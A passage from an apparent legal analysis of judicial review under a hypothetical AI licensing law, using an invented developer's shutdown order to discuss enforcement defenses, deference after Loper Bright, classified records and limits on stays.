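Part (e) meets the McLaughlin test because it expressly bars courts from considering an order's validity in civil and criminal enforcement cases. If Congress kept part (a) but dropped part (e), Pellworth could defend itself against a fine by challenging the shutdown order.

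However, part (e) does not mention the validity of the Act, so a defendant could probably still argue that the Act is unconstitutional. Part (e) also has little effect after a license denial, because a company prosecuted for training without a license would still lack one even if it proved that the denial was wrong.

Justice Kagan, dissenting in McLaughlin with two colleagues, warned that companies would now break rules first and challenge them later. Her example was a company that ships plutonium by air despite a safety rule. The majority replied that many companies would rather sue early than risk ruinous liability. That is probably true of Pellworth if the fines are similar to the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day. It may not be true of a developer near bankruptcy, which has little left to lose.

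The majority also noted that a company may be unable to raise the same question again if it challenges an order early and loses. Part (e) would therefore matter most to companies that never petitioned.

### Pellworth and a company founded two years later

Suppose Pellworth lets June 9, 2028, pass without filing a petition. On August 1 it switches the model back on, and in October the government sues for a fine. Under part (e), the judge can ask whether the order covers this model and whether Pellworth disobeyed it. Evidence that the office misread its tests is irrelevant, as Yakus's evidence about beef prices was. Pellworth has little ground for complaint, because it knew about the order from the first day and could have challenged it in court. If the government prosecuted the company instead, Pellworth could also rely on Rutledge's objections to a divided criminal trial and on the absence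 of a war.

Suppose the Act makes it unlawful for anyone to run a model that is under a shutdown order. Quillmere, an invented company founded in June 2030, starts selling a coding tool that September. The tool is built on a copy of Pellworth's model that Quillmere bought from a bankrupt reseller. On January 13, 2031, the office sends Quillmere the 2028 order, and the government sues it for a fine covering the past four months.

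Quillmere's 30 days start with that notice, so it can petition the D.C. Circuit until February 12. But the clause does not require the trial judge to wait for the D.C. Circuit, so the fine could come first. The clause also does not specify whether Quillmere still owes the money if the D.C. Circuit later sets the order aside. The Court in Yakus left open a similar question about a defendant who is still pursuing a challenge.

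If the deadline in part (b) ran from the date of the order, Quillmere's time would have expired two years before the company existed, and part (e) would leave it with no court that could consider the order. In McLaughlin, the Supreme Court warned that such a bar could violate due process, especially for parties that did not exist when the agency acted. Even Kagan would have let a new business raise the defense under the Hobbs Act if it had no practical way to sue earlier. She relied on an exception in the APA, and part (e) has no similar exception.

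A drafter could add that exception to part (e) by allowing the defense when the defendant had no adequate opportunity to petition in time. Part (e) should also require the trial judge to wait for a ruling on any pending petition and to cancel the penalty if the D.C. Circuit sets the order aside. Canceling every penalty would tempt a developer that expects to win to keep its model running while it litigates, so Congress could limit that relief to developers that stopped running the model when they received the order.

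### Deadlines for the judges

Part (b) requires Pellworth, but not the court, to act quickly. The 1942 Act required the Emergency Court to adopt rules that would speed up its cases, and the Supreme Court to hear them early. The Administrator had to respond within 30 days of a protest or 90 days of the regulation, whichever came later. But he could respond by giving the objector an opportunity to submit more evidence, so the meat dealers' protests could drag on. The specimen clause avoids that kind of delay because it has no protest stage.

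The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for the district court's schedule but not for its ruling. Congress has occasionally set deadlines for rulings too. A 1996 law on death-penalty cases requires federal courts of appeals to decide cases from qualifying states within 120 days of the final brief. If a court misses that deadline, the state can ask the Supreme Court to order it to rule.

A similar deadline for the D.C. Circuit would have to be realistic. The default briefing schedule alone takes 131 days, so a 90-day limit would require the office to produce its record much sooner and both sides to file their briefs faster. The law would also need to specify what happens if the court misses the deadline. If the shutdown order lapsed on the 91st day, a dangerous model could return to service because the court needed another week to decide.

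Lifting part (d)'s ban on stays at that point would be safer, because the court could then suspend the order if Pellworth's case looked strong. If Pellworth petitioned on May 15, it could ask for a stay on August 13, probably months before a judgment.

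## How much the court must defer to the agency

Under part (c), the D.C. Circuit may set an order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise contrary to law, or lacks substantial support in the record. Older statutes use nearly the same words, and courts have given most of those terms a fairly settled meaning.

### What each standard asks of a judge

The least deferential standard is *de novo* review, in which the judge decides the question afresh, without deferring to the agency's view.

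Under the substantial-evidence standard, the judge asks whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence in the record as enough to support the agency's finding. That evidence does not have to outweigh the evidence on the other side, so a court could sometimes uphold either of two opposite findings on the same record. Many statutes make findings of fact "conclusive" if substantial evidence supports them, which is normally the same test in different words. Immigration law has a more deferential version, under which findings stand "unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary".

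The arbitrary-and-capricious standard mainly tests the agency's reasoning. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a railroad case, the Supreme Court described the question as whether the agency's action was reasonable and reasonably explained. A correct decision can fail this test if the agency gave a bad reason for it. When the dispute is only about whether the evidence is strong enough, the D.C. Circuit treats this test as the same as the substantial-evidence test, following a 1984 opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia. The words "lacks substantial support" in part (c) therefore add little.

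### One refused permit under different standards

Suppose the Act requires the office to refuse a permit for any model that would "materially help" someone attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Pellworth has not trained its larger model yet, so it submits a pilot version trained with a tenth of the computing power. The office gives the pilot ten attempts at each of 40 simulated break-ins, and the pilot completes 14. Pellworth's engineers allowed only one attempt at each and counted 6. The office predicts that the larger model would complete 24, and Pellworth's expert predicts 16. The office's policy is to refuse any model that it expects to complete 20 or more.

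The three judges read all this and think the most likely number is 18. Pellworth would win on this point if they were deciding the question themselves, but under part (c) it would probably lose, because a reasonable person could accept a forecast of 24.

The case would be different if the record also included a letter from a university laboratory warning the office that ten attempts was unrealistic, because a real target would notice the first failures and lock the attacker out. If the office never answered the letter, Pellworth could win because the office had ignored a serious objection to its method, even if the judges privately expected the model to complete 24 break-ins. Pellworth would win only a new decision, not a permit.

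Pellworth also argues that free hacking tools can already complete the same break-ins, so a model that does no better gives nobody "material" help. This argument raises a question of law about whether the Act counts help that an attacker could get elsewhere. It also requires applying the law to the facts to decide whether the full model would help more than the free tools, and it is much less clear how a court should review that decision.

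The table compares part (c) with fresh review and with a clause that copies the immigration wording.

| Question in Pellworth's case | Fresh review | Part (c) | Immigration wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: what could the pilot do? | The judges choose between the counts | The office wins if its count is reasonable | The office wins unless the evidence compels another count |
| Prediction: would the full model complete 20 break-ins? | Pellworth wins if the judges expect 18 | The office wins if it explained its forecast and answered the letter | Probably the same as part (c) |
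| Law: does the Act count help available elsewhere? | The judges decide | The judges decide | The judges decide |
| Application: would this model "materially help" an attacker? | The judges decide | Disputed | Probably the office, unless the evidence compels another answer |
| Policy: is 20 the right cutoff? | The judges would have to choose a cutoff themselves | The office wins if its choice is reasonable and explained | The same as part (c), because a cutoff is not a finding of fact |

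### Questions of law after Loper Bright

Until 2024, the office would have had a good chance of winning the dispute about free tools. Under a rule named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the court would have read the statute differently.

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that rule. Fishing companies had challenged a regulation that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch, and the lower courts had ruled for the government under Chevron. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the APA, which directs the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". He noted that the APA requires deference to agencies on facts and policy but not on legal questions. He wrote that even an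 ambiguous statute has a best reading, which the court must find.

Judges may still give weight to the office's interpretation of the Act if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent, and especially if the office adopted it soon after the law passed. An office that explained in its first year why help from free tools doesn't matter would be in a much better position than one that first took that view in Pellworth's refusal letter.

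Loper Bright probably applies to the specimen clause. The government might argue that it doesn't, because part (c) replaces the APA's review provision and omits its sentence about questions of law. But part (c) lets the court set aside an order that is "contrary to law", and the Supreme Court described independent judgment on legal questions as a tradition much older than the APA.

Congress can still give an agency the power to settle what a term means. Loper Bright cites a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. Congress can also let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or give it discretion through a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides how far the delegated power extends and whether the agency used it sensibly.

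An AI licensing law could likewise provide that "materially help" has the meaning the office gives it by regulation. If the office then defined the phrase to include help that is available elsewhere, Pellworth would have to show that the definition was unreasonable or went beyond what Congress had delegated. Offering a better reading would no longer be enough. A definition that covered a model for writing satire about the power company would plainly go too far. Congress must also give the office some principle to follow, though the Supreme Court has rarely struck down a law for failing to do so.

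The disadvantage of delegation is that a later administration could rewrite the definition. A reading by the D.C. Circuit would be harder to change, so developers could more easily plan training runs that take many months and cost billions. Delegation makes more sense for technical thresholds, which the office will need to update as models improve, than for basic questions such as which companies need a license.

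### Whether Congress could order courts to accept the office's reading

A drafter might prefer a blunter clause, such as "The court shall accept the office's interpretation of this Act unless it is unreasonable." That clause would restore the Chevron rule for this one statute.

One argument for allowing Congress to require deference on legal questions is that the Supreme Court based Loper Bright on the APA, an ordinary statute to which Congress can make exceptions. Chief Justice Roberts even reasoned that Congress would have written a deferential standard for legal questions into the APA if it had wanted one, which seems to assume that it could have. Congress has also required a kind of deference on law before. A 1996 statute generally stops federal judges from granting relief to a state prisoner merely because the state courts applied federal law wrongly; the error must also have been unreasonable.

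Opponents would first object on constitutional grounds. Roberts opened his analysis with the courts' constitutional duty to say what the law is, and he accepted delegations only within "constitutional limits". Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Chevron deference violated the separation of powers because it made judges give up part of their judicial power. On his view, Congress could not restore it. The prisoner statute is a weak precedent here, because it requires deference to judges in another court system and limits only one remedy. The proposed sentence would make the D.C. Circuit uphold an order against Pellworth even if it believed the Act did not authorize the order.

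Urias-Orellana v. Bondi, decided on March 4, 2026, has something for both sides of the argument over deference. A family from El Salvador had sought asylum after repeated death threats. The immigration judge believed their account but ruled that what had happened to them was not serious enough to count as persecution. According to *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access* (Valdez, 2026), six courts of appeals had been deciding that kind of question afresh and five had deferred to the agency.

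The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the five. Dallas reports in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute* that the justices held that a court may reverse only if the record would compel any reasonable adjudicator to disagree. They relied on the immigration statute's wording about conclusive findings and on a 1992 decision that, in their view, Congress had adopted when it amended the law.

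The family argued that Loper Bright entitled them to a fresh decision. The justices answered in a footnote, which the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) quotes in full, that Loper Bright does not apply when a particular statute "mandates deferential review". The government would quote those words to defend almost any deference clause. But nobody disputed what had happened to the family, and the justices were deciding who applies the word "persecution" to those events. They did not say that an agency could give the word a meaning that a court thought wrong.

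In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026), the Supreme Court called the agency's decision "mixed" and held that Congress wanted courts to defer to all of it, including the application of the law. Valdez reads the ruling more narrowly, as treating the question as strictly factual. The Court's own description is good authority for a clause that requires deference when the office applies the Act's danger threshold to a particular model.

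Part (c) does not clearly do that. An AI law would have no precedent like the 1992 decision to support it, and Urias-Orellana left open how courts should review mixed questions when a statute is silent. A drafter who wants deference on them should add that the office's findings, "including its application of this Act to the facts", are conclusive if substantial evidence supports them. Courts would probably uphold that sentence, but they might not uphold an order to accept the office's reading of the Act itself. The drafter has little reason to take that risk, because Congress can let the office define the important terms by regulation.

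### Predictions about models nobody has trained

The central issue in Pellworth's case is a forecast, and courts defer to agencies' scientific forecasts more than to almost anything else. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently storing certain nuclear waste would have no significant environmental effect. No permanent storage site existed, and the Commission admitted that it could not be certain. The D.C. Circuit rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science, a court must generally be at its most deferential.

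The Commission had earned that deference by openly discussing the uncertainty, using the assumption for a limited purpose, and overstating other risks to compensate for possibly understating this one. If the AI office reported a range, such as 15 to 30 break-ins, and explained why it was acting on the upper half, it could rely on Baltimore Gas with some confidence. A bare statement that the model would complete 24 break-ins would be easier to attack.

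The Supreme Court repeated the point in Seven County in 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after writing more than 3,600 pages on the environmental effects. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the board had not fully studied the oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told courts not to micromanage an agency's choices about what to study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". In both of these cases, the justices corrected the D.C. Circuit for questioning the agency too much, despite that court's reputation for deferring on science.

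It is unclear how far Seven County reaches. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that it may have clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Pellworth would stress that the environmental law in that case requires only that an agency write an adequate report and does not dictate its decision, whereas the AI Act would set a threshold that the office must apply correctly. The government would answer that the justices described deference to scientific predictions as basic administrative law and did not suggest that it applied only to environmental reports. The government has the stronger argument on forecasts.

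The opinion also helps the government on questions that mix law and fact. The environmental law requires a "detailed" report. The justices said that courts decide what "detailed" means, but that the agency mostly decides whether a particular report has enough detail. By the same reasoning, the judges would decide whether the Act counts help from free tools, and the office would have wide latitude to decide whether Pellworth's model helps more than those tools do.

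A serious objection to this much deference in AI cases is that judges defer because the agency knows more than they do, but a developer may know more about its own model than the agency does. If the office has only a few qualified testers, its forecast could be a guess that a court then treats as expertise. The best protection within part (c) is the requirement of a reasoned explanation, which can be demanding. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an air-pollution plan for 23 states, even though the agency's engineering may have been sound. The Court found that the agency had probably failed to explain why the plan would still make sense if some of those states dropped out, as about half had by then.

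### Refusals by the million

FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (2025) is the closest precedent for a licensing office that is still deciding what evidence to require. The FDA had given e-cigarette makers until September 2020 to apply for permission, and received applications for more than 6 million products, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its earlier guidance said it did not expect long-term studies, but did not specify which studies it did expect.

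In July 2021 the FDA wrote in an internal memorandum that an application to sell a flavored e-cigarette product would probably fail without a randomized trial or a study following users over time. The next month it replaced the memorandum with one that allowed other reliable studies comparing flavored products with tobacco-flavored ones. In September it rejected applications from two makers of e-cigarette liquids with names like "Iced Pineapple Express", finding that they had not shown that sweet flavors helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the attraction for teenagers. The agency did not review their plans to keep the products away from minors, because it had seen no such plan work.

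The full Fifth Circuit in effect called this a bait and switch and ruled for the companies. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on most points. It asked whether the FDA had changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change, given good reasons for it and considered how far people had relied on the old policy. After reading the guidance closely, the justices found no real change in the scientific evidence the agency wanted. They also accepted that the agency could develop its standard by deciding applications one at a time.

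This leaves a new AI office a lot of room to learn as it goes. Suppose its guidance had asked for "rigorous testing" and it then refused Pellworth a license for allowing only one attempt per break-in. Pellworth would probably lose if it argued that the refusal was an unfair surprise. Its argument would be much stronger if the guidance had said that one attempt was enough. Even then, the government could dispute whether nonbinding guidance counts as a policy for this purpose. The Regulatory Review points out that the Supreme Court left that question open.

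The justices did not decide what should follow from the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans, and sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit. Under one line of cases, a court must return a flawed decision to the agency, because judges may not guess what the agency would have done, while under another, a court ignores errors that made no difference. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment credits the justices with at least laying out the conflict clearly. An AI developer would also submit a plan, perhaps for screening customers and watching for misuse, and an office convinced that such plans never work might not read it. That would be hard to excuse in an office that received a handful of applications a year, when the FDA had millions.

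The e-cigarette cases also show how much the burden of proof matters. Under the tobacco law, the FDA must refuse a product if the applicant has not shown that selling it would be appropriate for public health, so a gap in the applicant's evidence is enough for a refusal. If the AI Act put the same burden on Pellworth, the office could defend its refusal without proving that the full model would be dangerous, and a deferential court would almost always uphold it. Where a license restricts speech, the First Amendment may put the burden on the government instead.

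A change in how the office reads the Act is legally different from a change in what evidence it asks for. The D.C. Circuit has said that Loper Bright undercuts challenges based on an agency's changed reading of a statute, because the court now looks for the best reading itself. Notice & Comment argues that agencies must still justify changes of policy. Pellworth would therefore gain little by arguing that the office used to read "materially help" more narrowly, though the inconsistency does make the new reading less persuasive.

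### When the record is secret

So far Pellworth has been able to see how the office tested its model. If the tests are classified, Pellworth may never learn that the office allowed ten attempts at each break-in, and so could not object to that.

Congress has already combined deferential review with secret evidence in the law on foreign terrorist organizations, 8 U.S.C. § 1189. The Secretary of State may designate a foreign group that engages in terrorism and threatens the security of the United States or its nationals. Banks must then freeze the group's funds, and anyone who knowingly supports it commits a crime. The group has 30 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. The court reviews the designation on the administrative record, but the government may also give the judges classified information that the group and its lawyers never see. The court may set a designation aside on nearly the same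 grounds as in part (c), except that the classified material also counts as support.

The most persistent challenger was the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group designated in 1997. Its first petition failed in 1999. The D.C. Circuit said it could decide only whether the Secretary's information, taken at face value, was sufficient, and could not judge whether the information was true. It also declined to review the finding that the group threatened national security, which it considered a political judgment.

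The group did better with procedural arguments. In 2001 the court held in a related case that the Secretary had to give notice and let the organizations answer the unclassified evidence, but it left the designations in place. It upheld a new designation in 2003. In 2010 it found that the Secretary had shown the group the unclassified evidence too late, but left the designation in place while she reconsidered. She still had not decided two years later, so the court gave her four months to do so. The State Department removed the group from the list in September 2012, fifteen years after adding it. Other groups lost in 2002 and 2006, and the judges did not set aside a designation in any of these cases.

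Pellworth could expect somewhat better treatment because the evidence against it would come from tests of its own software, not from informers abroad. It could run those tests itself and put the results in the record while its application was pending. But the 1999 ruling suggests that if the Act told the office to refuse any model that "threatens national security", the D.C. Circuit might decline to review that finding too. Judges can test a threshold based on what a model can do, such as completing certain kinds of break-ins, against evidence. Deference on national security was also an issue in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War.

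Part (c) doesn't mention classified evidence, but a court could still consider it. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the government had revoked two foreign pilots' American pilot certificates because it considered the pilots security risks. The D.C. Circuit held that it had inherent authority to read the classified part of the record in private, and it upheld the revocations.

A drafter should therefore deal with secrecy expressly. In 1996 Congress created a special court for deporting foreigners suspected of terrorism. Its rules generally require an unclassified summary of the secret evidence that is good enough for the person to prepare a defense, and they provide security-cleared lawyers for some defendants. That court had still heard no case decades later, so the model is untested. For Pellworth, the summary should at least give the type of task, the number of attempts and the scores, which the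 office could usually disclose without publishing instructions for an attack. Few lawyers could tell whether ten attempts was a fair test, so the clause should let the company nominate a technical expert for clearance as well as a lawyer. The office should start the clearance process when it receives the application, because clearance can take longer than the 30 days that part (b) allows for a petition.

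## Limits on stays and injunctions while the case is heard

Under part (d) of the specimen clause, the model the office switched off on May 10, 2028, would stay off until the D.C. Circuit's final judgment, probably in mid-December. Without part (d), Pellworth could ask for a stay in its first week and might get a ruling before the end of May.

### The ordinary power to suspend an order

Courts had the power to stay agency orders before the APA existed. The Federal Communications Commission had let a radio station in Columbus, Ohio, change its frequency and raise its power. The owner of a Cincinnati station appealed and asked for a stay. The Communications Act did not mention stays in appeals of that kind, and the agency argued that the court therefore could not grant one. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Scripps-Howard Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1942) that the appeals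 court could grant the stay, because an appellate court may preserve the existing state of affairs while it decides a case.

Section 705 of the APA (*Relief pending review*, U.S. Code, 2009) gives reviewing courts a similar power. A court may postpone the effective date of an agency's action or "preserve status or rights" during the case. It may attach conditions, and it may go only as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury.

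The modern test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw reproduces. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, asked a court of appeals to suspend his deportation while it considered his petition. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh four factors:

- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
- whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay;
- whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
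- where the public interest lies.

Chief Justice Roberts called the first two factors the most critical. The last two merge when the government is the opposing party, because the government's interest is the public interest.

Pellworth would normally have to ask the office for a stay before it went to the court. Lost money usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, but Pellworth's lost revenue probably would, because the APA allows no damages. In Ohio v. EPA, the air-pollution case, the Supreme Court gave weight to costs that the challengers could never recover. Pellworth would struggle to show that a stay serves the public interest, because the office would file a sworn statement about what a hostile government could do with the model.

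A large public harm can defeat a stay even if the applicant has a real grievance. In 1995, U.S. Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens lifted a stay that had halted a nationwide auction of wireless licenses. The company that had obtained the stay was interested in 3 of the 493 licenses. Stevens thought a nationwide delay would hurt the public more than the auction would hurt the company, and that the lower court could still grant relief afterwards.

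Judges sometimes put an order on hold for a few days just to read the papers, which is called an administrative stay. Vladeck (2026), in *245. Irreparable Harm, “Administrative” Stays, and the White House Ballroom*, complains that the Supreme Court has hardly any standard for granting one. His example is a one-sentence order by Chief Justice Roberts in August 2026 that let construction of the White House ballroom continue. In an AI case, a four-day administrative stay of the shutdown order would let Pellworth finish a training run that had three days left. Part (d) would rule out even these short stays.

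### Weighing the two possible mistakes

A judge who rules on a stay can make two mistakes: leaving an unlawful order in force, or suspending a lawful one. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner turned the choice into a formula in a contract dispute between medical suppliers. In Pellworth's case, let *p* be its chance of winning, *A* the irreparable harm it suffers if a wrongful order stays in force, and *D* the harm to the public if the court suspends a lawful order. The court should suspend the order when

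*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Rearranged, Pellworth needs a chance of winning greater than *D* / (*A* + *D*).

The table applies the formula with invented numbers. In the first row, the office has halted a model already on sale, and Pellworth will lose $600 million before judgment. In the other two rows, the office has halted a training run two months before completion, which costs Pellworth $200 million. If the finished model is dangerous, a thief might steal its weights and cause $100 billion of damage. These two rows differ only in how likely that damage is.

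| Halted activity | Pellworth's chance of winning | *A* | *D* | *p* × *A* | (1 − *p*) × *D* | Chance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale | 40% | $600 million | $150 million | $240 million | $90 million | 20% | Suspend the order |
| Training run, 1-in-100 risk of disaster | 60% | $200 million | $1 billion | $120 million | $400 million | 83% | Leave it in force |
| Training run, 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster | 60% | $200 million | $100 million | $120 million | $40 million | 33% | Suspend the order |

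Under the formula, an order against a product deserves different treatment from an order against a training run. Pellworth can switch a product off again in December if it loses, so the public bears the risk for about seven months. Once a training run is complete, however, the weights exist whatever the court decides.

It also has serious weaknesses. The two training rows have opposite results because one estimate differs tenfold, and nobody has the data to tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk. An official who describes a large enough disaster can defeat any request. If the possible damage were $100 trillion, a 1-in-1,000 risk would make *D* $100 billion, and Pellworth would need a 99.8 percent chance of winning.

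The formula also assumes that suspending an unlawful order does the public no harm. Pellworth might win because the office ignored a letter from a university laboratory, even if the model is dangerous. Under the deferential standard in part (c), the office can also win with a forecast that was reasonable but wrong, in which case a stay would have hurt nobody. A judge therefore needs to estimate separately whether the order is lawful and whether the model is dangerous.

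The formula also covers only suspending the order or leaving it alone, while section 705 allows for options in between. A judge could let the training run finish on condition that Pellworth keep the weights in a facility the office had approved and release nothing before judgment. If those conditions cut the risk of theft from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the case would move from the table's second row to its third. A complete ban on interim relief removes this option along with the riskier ones.

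Courts do not follow the formula strictly. It would give Pellworth a stay in the first row with a 40 percent chance of winning, but *Trump v. California* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on an election order, requires an applicant to show that it is likely to succeed. The D.C. Circuit has left open whether a very strong showing of harm can make up for a weaker case. Trial judges apply much the same test under section 705 as for an injunction, and a Massachusetts judge called the two standards identical in *VAM v. USCIS* (2026). Pellworth would be wise to assume that it needs better than even odds.

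### Five designs, from mildest to strictest

Congress has often let agencies act before a court reviews their decisions. The mildest statutes provide only that filing a case does not by itself suspend the order. In immigration law, by contrast, a petition for review automatically stopped most deportations until Congress reversed the rule in 1996.

The drug laws limit courts only mildly. Under 21 U.S.C. § 824(d), the Attorney General can immediately suspend a pharmacy's or distributor's registration to handle controlled drugs if there is an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". The suspension lasts through any court review unless the Attorney General withdraws it or a court dissolves it. In February 2012 the Drug Enforcement Administration suspended the registration of a Cardinal Health warehouse in Florida over its shipments of painkillers. A federal judge in Washington blocked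 the suspension within a day, heard both sides, and let it take effect on February 29, after a delay of less than four weeks.

Mine closures take effect even faster. Under 30 U.S.C. § 817, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger orders everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to deal with the problem. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. The mine operator can challenge the order before the independent commission, but it can also reopen by removing the danger. An AI law should give developers the same option. If Pellworth could restart its model as soon as a retest showed that it no longer completed the break-ins, it often wouldn't need a stay.

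A stricter design raises the burden of proof. The 1996 immigration law forbids courts to "enjoin" a person's deportation unless the person shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that the law prohibits the deportation. Under the formula, a judge who takes that phrase to require a 75 percent chance of success is in effect assuming that the public's possible harm is three times Pellworth's. That ratio may be about right for some training runs, but it is hard to defend for a product whose main risk is a small increase in phishing emails.

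In Nken's case, seven justices refused to apply this burden to stays. Roberts explained that an injunction tells a person what to do, whereas a stay temporarily suspends the order that gives officials their authority. He also saw little point in a stay that a court could grant only after effectively deciding the whole case. Justices Alito and Thomas objected that a stay is a kind of injunction and that the majority had nullified the provision. The FRONTIER Act avoids that dispute because its standard expressly covers stays. But under the government's likely reading of that standard, a court would have to effectively decide the whole case before granting a stay, which is the result Roberts thought odd.

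Congress can also limit relief to the people who sue. Another part of the same immigration law, 8 U.S.C. § 1252(f)(1), lets lower courts block certain provisions only for an individual already in proceedings. This severely restricts challenges to a general policy, but it would affect Pellworth little because a shutdown order names one developer.

Aviation law relies on fast appeals when a revocation takes effect immediately. A pilot or airline that appeals a revoked certificate to the National Transportation Safety Board can normally keep flying, but under 49 U.S.C. § 44709, the Federal Aviation Administration can make the revocation effective at once by declaring an emergency. The pilot or airline then has 48 hours to dispute the emergency. The Board must rule on that dispute within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days of filing. On the same timetable, Pellworth could dispute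 the emergency on May 12 and get a ruling by May 17, then a decision on the order itself by July 11.

Ten or fourteen days would be a more realistic limit for the D.C. Circuit to rule on a stay, because the three judges would be learning about AI testing as they went, whereas the Board has long experience with pilots and aircraft. Congress could ban stays during that period and apply the ordinary test afterwards. This would give the office time to assemble its evidence and spare judges from having to rule on a model's hacking ability overnight.

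The strictest design is a complete bar on stays and injunctions. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually takes over as receiver and sells the bank's business, often within a weekend. A court order stopping the sale on Friday night could start a run on the bank by Monday. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1821(j), no court may "restrain or affect" the receiver's use of its powers.

Bank law is less harsh than that sentence sounds. People with claims against the failed bank can seek money through a claims process and then in court, and many banks have 30 days to ask a judge to remove the receiver. The Supreme Court held in Collins v. Yellen that a similar bar does not protect actions beyond the agency's powers. A developer that wins under part (d) gets no money, but Congress could change that by compensating developers for wrongful shutdowns. This would make a ban on stays much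 fairer, and the prospect of paying would give the office a reason to be careful.

| Design | Enacted example | Earliest realistic restart for Pellworth after an order on May 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing does not suspend the order | Drug registrations | Mid-May, if a judge is persuaded |
| Higher burden of proof | Injunctions against deportation | Late May, if the order is plainly unlawful |
| Relief only for those who sue | Injunctions against certain immigration provisions | Mid-May for Pellworth; others must sue separately |
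| Short deadline for a ruling | Emergency aviation orders | May 17 |
| Complete bar | Bank receiverships; part (d) | December |

### Would a complete bar stand?

Part (d) is clear enough to take away the power to grant stays. In both Scripps-Howard and Nken, the Supreme Court refused to find that Congress had removed that power, because Congress had not clearly said so. Part (d) mentions stays and also covers orders forbidding enforcement. A clause saying only that no court may "enjoin" a shutdown order would probably leave the D.C. Circuit free to stay it.

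Whether the Constitution allows such a bar is less certain. The government's best peacetime precedent is Miller v. French (2000). Prisoners in Indiana had won an injunction over the conditions in their prison. A 1996 law let states move to end such injunctions, and the motion would automatically suspend the injunction after 30 days, or 90 if the judge found good cause, until the judge ruled. The Supreme Court held that the law left judges no power to prevent the suspension. Five justices also held that this did not violate the separation of powers, because the judge still decided the case and could end the suspension by ruling.

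The same is true of part (d), since the D.C. Circuit could lift a shutdown order by deciding the petition. But the justices in Miller did not decide whether Congress could set a time limit so short that it interfered with the courts' work, or whether the prisoners had a fair chance to be heard. Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought the law might be unconstitutional if a judge could not reasonably finish within the time allowed. Pellworth could raise the same objection to a seven-month wait.

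Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez (2022) helps the government less. Immigrants detained for more than six months had won injunctions that gave whole classes of detainees the right to bond hearings. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that § 1252(f)(1) allows such injunctions only for individuals. The justices enforced that limit without suggesting that Congress lacked the power to impose it. However, each detainee could still ask a judge for an individual injunction, an option not open to Pellworth.

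In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts probably may not issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. Six justices found that the powers Congress gave the courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789 did not include relief broader than the plaintiffs needed. The government could argue that if the power to issue injunctions comes from Congress, Congress can withhold it. But every justice in the majority accepted that a court may fully protect the party in front of it, which is the power part (d) removes. The Court also based its ruling on the statute and did not decide the constitutional arguments.

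These cases suggest that part (d) would probably survive a challenge to its text, since the Supreme Court also upheld a wartime ban on interim relief in Yakus. It would be most vulnerable in a particular case where the final judgment would come too late to help, such as a challenge to an order to destroy a model's weights. Orders that restrict speech raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment requires prompt review of some licensing decisions.

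A complete bar could also lead the D.C. Circuit to rule too quickly, which its supporters would not want. If a shutdown order looked plainly unlawful, the court could not suspend it while considering the case, but part (d) would not prevent the judges from deciding the petition in a week and explaining their reasons later. The office would then lose permanently on a hurried reading of technical evidence, whereas a stay would have given it months to persuade the judges. Pellworth could also lose on a hurried reading.

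Courts often get quick rulings on stays wrong. *Justice on the Fly*, a study of deportation cases after Nken, found that courts had denied a stay in about half of the appeals that immigrants eventually won, and it recommends temporary automatic stays. Roberts had reasoned in Nken that people who won after deportation could come back, but in 2012 the government admitted to the Court that it had overstated how regularly it helped them return. A judge in an AI case should closely question any assurance that a halted developer can easily resume.

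Part (d) also restricts only one side. If Pellworth won in December, the government could still ask the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to stay the judgment. A fairer version would put the D.C. Circuit's judgment into effect at once unless the government met the ordinary test for a stay.

### Relief for people who did not sue

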